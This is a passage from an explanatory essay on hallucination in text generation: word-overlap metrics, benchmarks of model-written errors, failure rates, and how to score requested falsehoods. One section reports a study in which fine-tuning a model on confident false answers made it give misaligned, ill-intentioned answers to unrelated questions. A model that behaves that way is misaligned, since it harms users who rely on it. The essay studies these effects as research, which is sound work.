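Here *x* is the data, *y* is the text, and *W<sub>x</sub>* and *W<sub>y</sub>* are the sets of words in each. A score of 0 means every word in the text is also in the data. The score is a crude measure of hallucination. If field names count as part of the data, "Aromi serves affordable Italian dishes" scores 0.6, because three of its five words are missing from the record. "Aromi has a low customer rating" scores only 0.33, although the rating is invented.

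The other estimate allows for paraphrase by comparing two models trained on the same texts, one with access to the table and one without. The model with the table should be better at predicting a word that the table supports, such as a birth month. But if the table gives someone's occupation as writer and the text says "is a French writer", the model with the table may give "French" an even lower probability than the other model does, because it gives "writer" a high probability after "is a". The score is the proportion of words that the model with the table predicts wrongly and to which the other model gives a higher probability.

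Filippova divided the scores into five bands and, during training, put a tag for the band in front of each table. To get a faithful text, a user chooses the tag for the lowest band. Human raters judged 76% of sentences fully faithful with the word-overlap tags, 66% with the two-model tags, and 51% with the same kind of model without tags. The two-model version conveyed as much of the table as the model without tags, while the word-overlap version conveyed slightly less.

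Filippova mainly wanted to reduce hallucination, but pointed out that someone could also turn the setting up to get fluent sentences with unsupported information. One example in the paper shows this, though the raters only judged sentences written at the lowest setting. The setting controls how much the text strays from the data, but not where, so a user couldn't use it to ask for the wrong cuisine and the right price.

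*Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (2023) describes a similar tag, also meant to increase faithfulness, for text generated from knowledge graphs. A prompt can now specify which facts to change, so these settings are mostly of historical interest for deliberate fabrication.

### Ordering errors from a language model

Researchers ask language models for errors mainly because natural ones are inconvenient. Qiu, Liu and colleagues, who built one of the newest benchmarks this way, observe that spontaneous hallucinations are relatively rare, unpredictable and expensive to label. When researchers request an error, they know in advance what should be wrong. They also spend less money. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024) paid less than a cent for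 each text that GPT-4 rewrote, compared with 20 cents for a person to label one.

In *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o alter about half of 7,457 expert-written summaries of book chapters. In one prompt, they asked it to add a sentence that "introduces some new information you make up". In the other, they asked it to rewrite a sentence so that it "utterly contradicts" the original. The added sentences roughly correspond to extrinsic hallucination, and the rewritten ones to intrinsic hallucination.

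Checking the altered summaries against whole chapters would have been expensive, so the researchers only measured perplexity, which is lower the better a language model predicts a text. It fell slightly, from 18.52 to 18.26, and they took this as a sign of quality. But low perplexity shows only that the summaries read smoothly, not that they contain the intended errors. A chapter is about ten times as long as its summary, so an invented sentence about a minor character could turn out to be true.

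*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents HaluCheck, a benchmark with a more thorough process. Most of its text section consists of real passages and answers in English and Chinese that language models have altered, giving 26,946 pairs of accurate and altered versions. The changes can be obvious, moderate or subtle. An obvious change turns an Israeli music duo from Tel Aviv into a Norwegian duo from Reykjavik. A subtle one keeps a song's title but slightly alters its record number and adds an invented mention in *Variety* magazine.

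Another 1,000 texts describe things that don't exist, such as an ancient sect in the "Kingdom of Virell". A fact-checker can correct particular words in the passage about the duo, but there are no true facts about Virell to restore.

Three language models from different developers wrote the errors, and all three then scored every result. Qiu and colleagues kept a text only if all the scores were high enough. They also inspected 100 examples from each part of the benchmark. In the text part, all 100 were valid, as were about 98% of the individual changes.

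The models were less reliable when altering records of AI agents using software tools, where they had to introduce an error at one step and adjust the later steps to match. After filtering, 92% of the English changes and 84% of the Chinese changes were valid.

These collections label a text "hallucinated" even though the model that wrote it was following instructions. The label makes sense for testing detectors, which have to classify the text without information about why it was written. But it would be unfair to count the same text towards GPT-4o's hallucination rate.

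### How often the request fails

A model told to supply a falsehood can fail by refusing, hinting that its answer is wrong, or accidentally writing something true. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, had to screen for these failures when they told models to answer mathematics and trivia questions incorrectly. Their trivia prompt included the warning "An answer that gives the true answer is a failed answer."

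For trivia, GPT-4o sorted the responses, and the researchers kept only confident wrong answers that didn't hint at the error. "You would go to Madrid to see the Eiffel Tower" is acceptable only without a disclaimer. For mathematics, they checked that the final number differed from the known answer. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) lists similar hints, including "supposedly" and "debunked", in texts that are supposed to convey a false claim from a document.

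A rewritten sentence is harder to check than a number. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of errors in scientific peer reviews, uses a language model to compare each altered sentence with the original and discards those that mean the same thing. This removes paraphrases, but it doesn't remove sentences whose meaning has changed but which are still true, as when "Aromi is an Italian restaurant" becomes "Aromi is a Mediterranean restaurant".

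For a study of how well people detect hallucinations, *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had three models write minor and major ones. The researchers checked the answers by hand, then had two language models confirm that no hallucinated answer entailed the correct one. "Mediterranean" in place of "Italian" would also pass this automatic test, because a Mediterranean restaurant need not be Italian. Van Deemter would call that sentence too weak, not false, so the manual check was essential.

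Few studies report how often the request fails, and they measure different things. The table includes the two collections written by people for comparison:

| Study | Request | Share that failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Rewrite a chatbot's answer so that it contains a hallucination | 5% were still faithful, according to people |
| Xu and colleagues | Add an error of a given type | 18% failed an automatic filter, and 34% of a sample that had passed then failed a human check |
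| Chen and colleagues | Rewrite a true statement as a false one (people) | About 27% rejected for any reason |
| Gupta and colleagues | Write a true, a false and an open sentence (people) | 16% to 21% got a different label from readers |

The 5% failure rate probably understates how hard the task was. Zhang and colleagues started from 100 answers by a simulated chatbot, and only 41 were faithful. For the other 59, GPT-4 could have succeeded by leaving the existing hallucination in place. If all five failures came from the 41 faithful answers, the failure rate for introducing a new error would be about 12%.

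Even so, GPT-4 was much better at producing unfaithful answers than faithful ones. When the researchers asked it to rewrite the same 100 answers faithfully, only 51 of the results were faithful. Writing a faithful answer is harder because one hallucination anywhere makes the answer unfaithful.

Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o correct texts from several tasks, including data-to-text generation, and asked for a particular type of hallucination each time. It sometimes failed to follow the instructions, produced the wrong type or marked the wrong words as the error. GPT-4o also filtered the results automatically, and 82.3% passed. Two human annotators then checked 1,240 of those and agreed that 66.37% met all the criteria. The researchers made others usable by editing them.

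If the human sample were representative, only about 55% of the original texts would have met the request in full (0.823 × 0.6637). This is a rough estimate because the sample gave each task and type equal weight. Many of the failures may still have contained a falsehood, but of the wrong type. Together, the two studies suggest that models from 2023 and 2024 could usually get something wrong on request, but had more trouble making the specific mistake requested. Current models are presumably better at both.

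Models may also introduce unrequested errors. Suppose a benchmark builder asks a model to change Aromi's cuisine to Norwegian, and the model also changes the price. If the builder records only the cuisine change, a detector that correctly flags the price will lose points for a false alarm. Qiu and colleagues have the models list their own changes, which helps only if the lists are complete.

### Do ordered errors resemble spontaneous ones?

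*Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, distinguishes natural errors from synthetic ones, which researchers create directly. It also describes semi-natural errors, which a model makes by itself after researchers make them more likely, such as by withholding information it needs to answer a question. According to *Mycelium*, success on synthetic errors doesn't necessarily carry over to natural ones, because the way errors are produced affects which ones appear.

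*Fact over Fiction* (2026), a paper on machine translation, cites an argument by Guerreiro and others that synthetic errors are fundamentally different from real translation hallucinations. Real hallucinations include translations completely detached from the source text, which someone trying to write a plausible mistake would be unlikely to produce.

Zhang and colleagues compared hallucinations that a model was told to produce with spontaneous ones, using conversations about topics such as films and books. The chatbot's spontaneous hallucinations most often gave an unsupported attribute to something already under discussion (54%), and only 5% introduced a new person or thing. The hallucinations GPT-4 was told to produce were fairly similar, with 53% giving an unsupported attribute and 16% introducing a new person or thing. In two older synthetic collections, 37% and 68% of the errors introduced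 a new person or thing.

GPT-4 may have done better because the researchers had it rewrite a chatbot's answers and didn't tell it which types of error to make. Its errors still didn't fully match the spontaneous ones, since 31% of the spontaneous errors fit none of the researchers' named patterns, compared with 5% of GPT-4's.

How easy the errors are to detect also depends on what researchers ask the model to write. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) had one model add unsupported or contradictory details to news summaries, and another write story endings that contradicted the story, such as one in which a bald character goes for a haircut. Their detector's F1 score, which combines the share of errors it finds with the share of its detections that are correct, was 0.97 to 0.99 on the news but only 0.75 on the stories. Even a simple count of new words worked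 reasonably well on the news. A developer could make a detector look almost perfect by testing it on invented details with distinctive words.

Different models also seem to make recognizably different errors on request. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) reports an average F1 of 0.938 for detectors trained and tested on errors from the same language model. With training data from a mixture of models, the average was 0.912. Without special training, language models averaged 0.613 at finding hallucinations they had written.

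The best evidence in favor of requested errors comes from Qiu and colleagues, who tested 14 models on HaluCheck and on collections of mostly natural hallucinations. The models' accuracy on the two was strongly correlated, at 0.95 in English and 0.87 in Chinese. For the agent records the correlation was only 0.17, although some other measures agreed better. According to *Mycelium*, FAVA, one of the collections they treat as natural, is synthetic, so the comparison may be less independent than it looks.

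A strong correlation means that errors made on request can help rank detectors, but not that they are good training material. When the same researchers trained two small models on HaluCheck, both improved on HaluCheck's own test set. On outside tests, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent records.

*On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) defends testing with synthetic errors, arguing that developers of a new system rarely have enough natural ones and that skipping the test would be worse. This seems right for an early version, but synthetic errors can't show how often the finished system will hallucinate, because the developers decide how many to include.

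### When the request is removed

A requested falsehood is harmless as long as the reader knows about the request. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues told a model to write wrong answers for use as training data, then deleted that instruction before using the answers. This left ordinary questions paired with confident false answers.

They then trained the model Qwen3.6-27B on answers with different degrees of wrongness. For the trivia question, a mild error puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extreme one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. Training on false answers also changed the model's behavior on unrelated questions. After training on mildly wrong mathematics, 4% of its answers to these questions were misaligned (broadly, harmful or ill-intentioned), compared with over 60% after training on the most wrong mathematics.

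The trained model wrote false answers but still gave the true ones a higher probability in multiple-choice tests. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency causes the misalignment. In a further experiment with 12 false claims about recent events, they compared training data from a model told to assert the claim with training data from a model given a coherent story in which the claim was true. The story-based data caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 claims, but it also made the trained model more likely to treat the falsehood as true.

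These results are about training on many false answers, so they give no reason to think that a model becomes misaligned by writing one description of a Norwegian Aromi.

### When the user wants a distorted text

Besides benchmark builders, who want false text for testing, some people want distorted text to give to readers. In *"Lying" in computer-generated texts*, Van Deemter and Reiter say that a system should arguably hallucinate or omit information in some cases. They give marketing as an obvious example, where people expect a text to leave out a product's weaknesses.

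That expectation covers only some distortions. Readers of an advertisement for Aromi won't be surprised if it leaves out the slow service, but they will probably assume that any award it mentions is real. The argument for omitting facts therefore doesn't justify inventing an award.

Their subtler example comes from their own experience with systems that summarize information about sick babies for friends and family. If a baby may die, the system probably shouldn't tell a grandmother with a heart condition, because the shock could cause a heart attack. Whoever designed the system has made that decision for the grandmother, who hasn't asked for a distorted text and doesn't know she is getting one.

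Van Deemter and Reiter allow for both hiding and distorting information, but their reasoning gives more support to hiding it. "The doctors are looking after her closely" could spare the grandmother worry without being false. "She is out of danger" would contradict the data and might lead the grandmother not to visit. A summary for the baby's doctors would need to state the risk.

A model that writes synthetic patient notes has to invent details without contradicting the data it is given. Suppose a hospital needs realistic notes for testing software but can't share real ones. It gives a model the codes for type 2 diabetes and a broken wrist, and asks for a doctor's note. The model has to invent the patient's age, the fall and the conversation in the clinic. These details are extrinsic hallucinations by the usual definition, but the note would be useless without them. If the note describes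 type 1 diabetes, however, it contradicts the codes, and software that learns from it will learn a false connection. Leaving out the wrist would be an error for the same reason. A single hallucination rate for such notes would count both the details the hospital needs and the mistakes it wants to avoid.

### Marking a text against the request

Consider a request to describe Aromi with the wrong cuisine and one invented award, and to keep everything else correct. The model has the usual record, with Italian food and low prices, and writes:

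> Aromi is a Norwegian restaurant. It won a regional award last year. Its prices are high.

Two evaluators could mark this text as follows. One compares it only with the record, using Ji and colleagues' definitions, and the other also considers the request:

| Sentence | Compared with the record | Considering the request |
|---|---|---|
| "Aromi is a Norwegian restaurant." | Intrinsic hallucination | Requested falsehood |
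| "It won a regional award last year." | Extrinsic hallucination | Requested falsehood |
| "Its prices are high." | Intrinsic hallucination | Error |

The first evaluator counts three hallucinations, while the second finds only one error, the price.

Now suppose that the model leaves the cuisine correct:

> Aromi is an Italian restaurant. It won a regional award last year. Its prices are low.

The award is the only hallucination in this text when compared with the record. The user also asked for the wrong cuisine and didn't get it, which is the text's only error relative to the request. Because a faithful sentence isn't a hallucination, the evaluator needs a separate category for requested falsehoods that the model leaves out.

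Adding two more possible answers shows how misleading the usual count can be:

| Cuisine, award and price in the text | Hallucinations compared with the record | Errors nobody requested | Requested falsehoods missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian, one award, high | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Norwegian, one award, low | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Italian, one award, low | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Italian, no award, low | 0 | 0 | 2 |

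The second text meets every part of the user's request, but by the usual count it has two hallucinations. The last text contains neither of the fabrications the user requested and gets a perfect score.

Keeping the last two columns separate is better than adding them up, because the errors have different consequences. If a teacher uses the text as an exercise, a missing falsehood makes students search for a mistake that isn't there. An unrequested falsehood is arguably worse, because a student who correctly spots the wrong price may be told that it isn't on the answer sheet.

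Some answers are harder to judge. "Aromi is a Mediterranean restaurant" doesn't get the cuisine wrong, so it doesn't supply the requested falsehood. A second award would be an unrequested addition, because the user asked for only one. But "regional" and "last year" shouldn't count as extra errors, because a user who asks for an invented award without specifying its type or date leaves those details to the writer.
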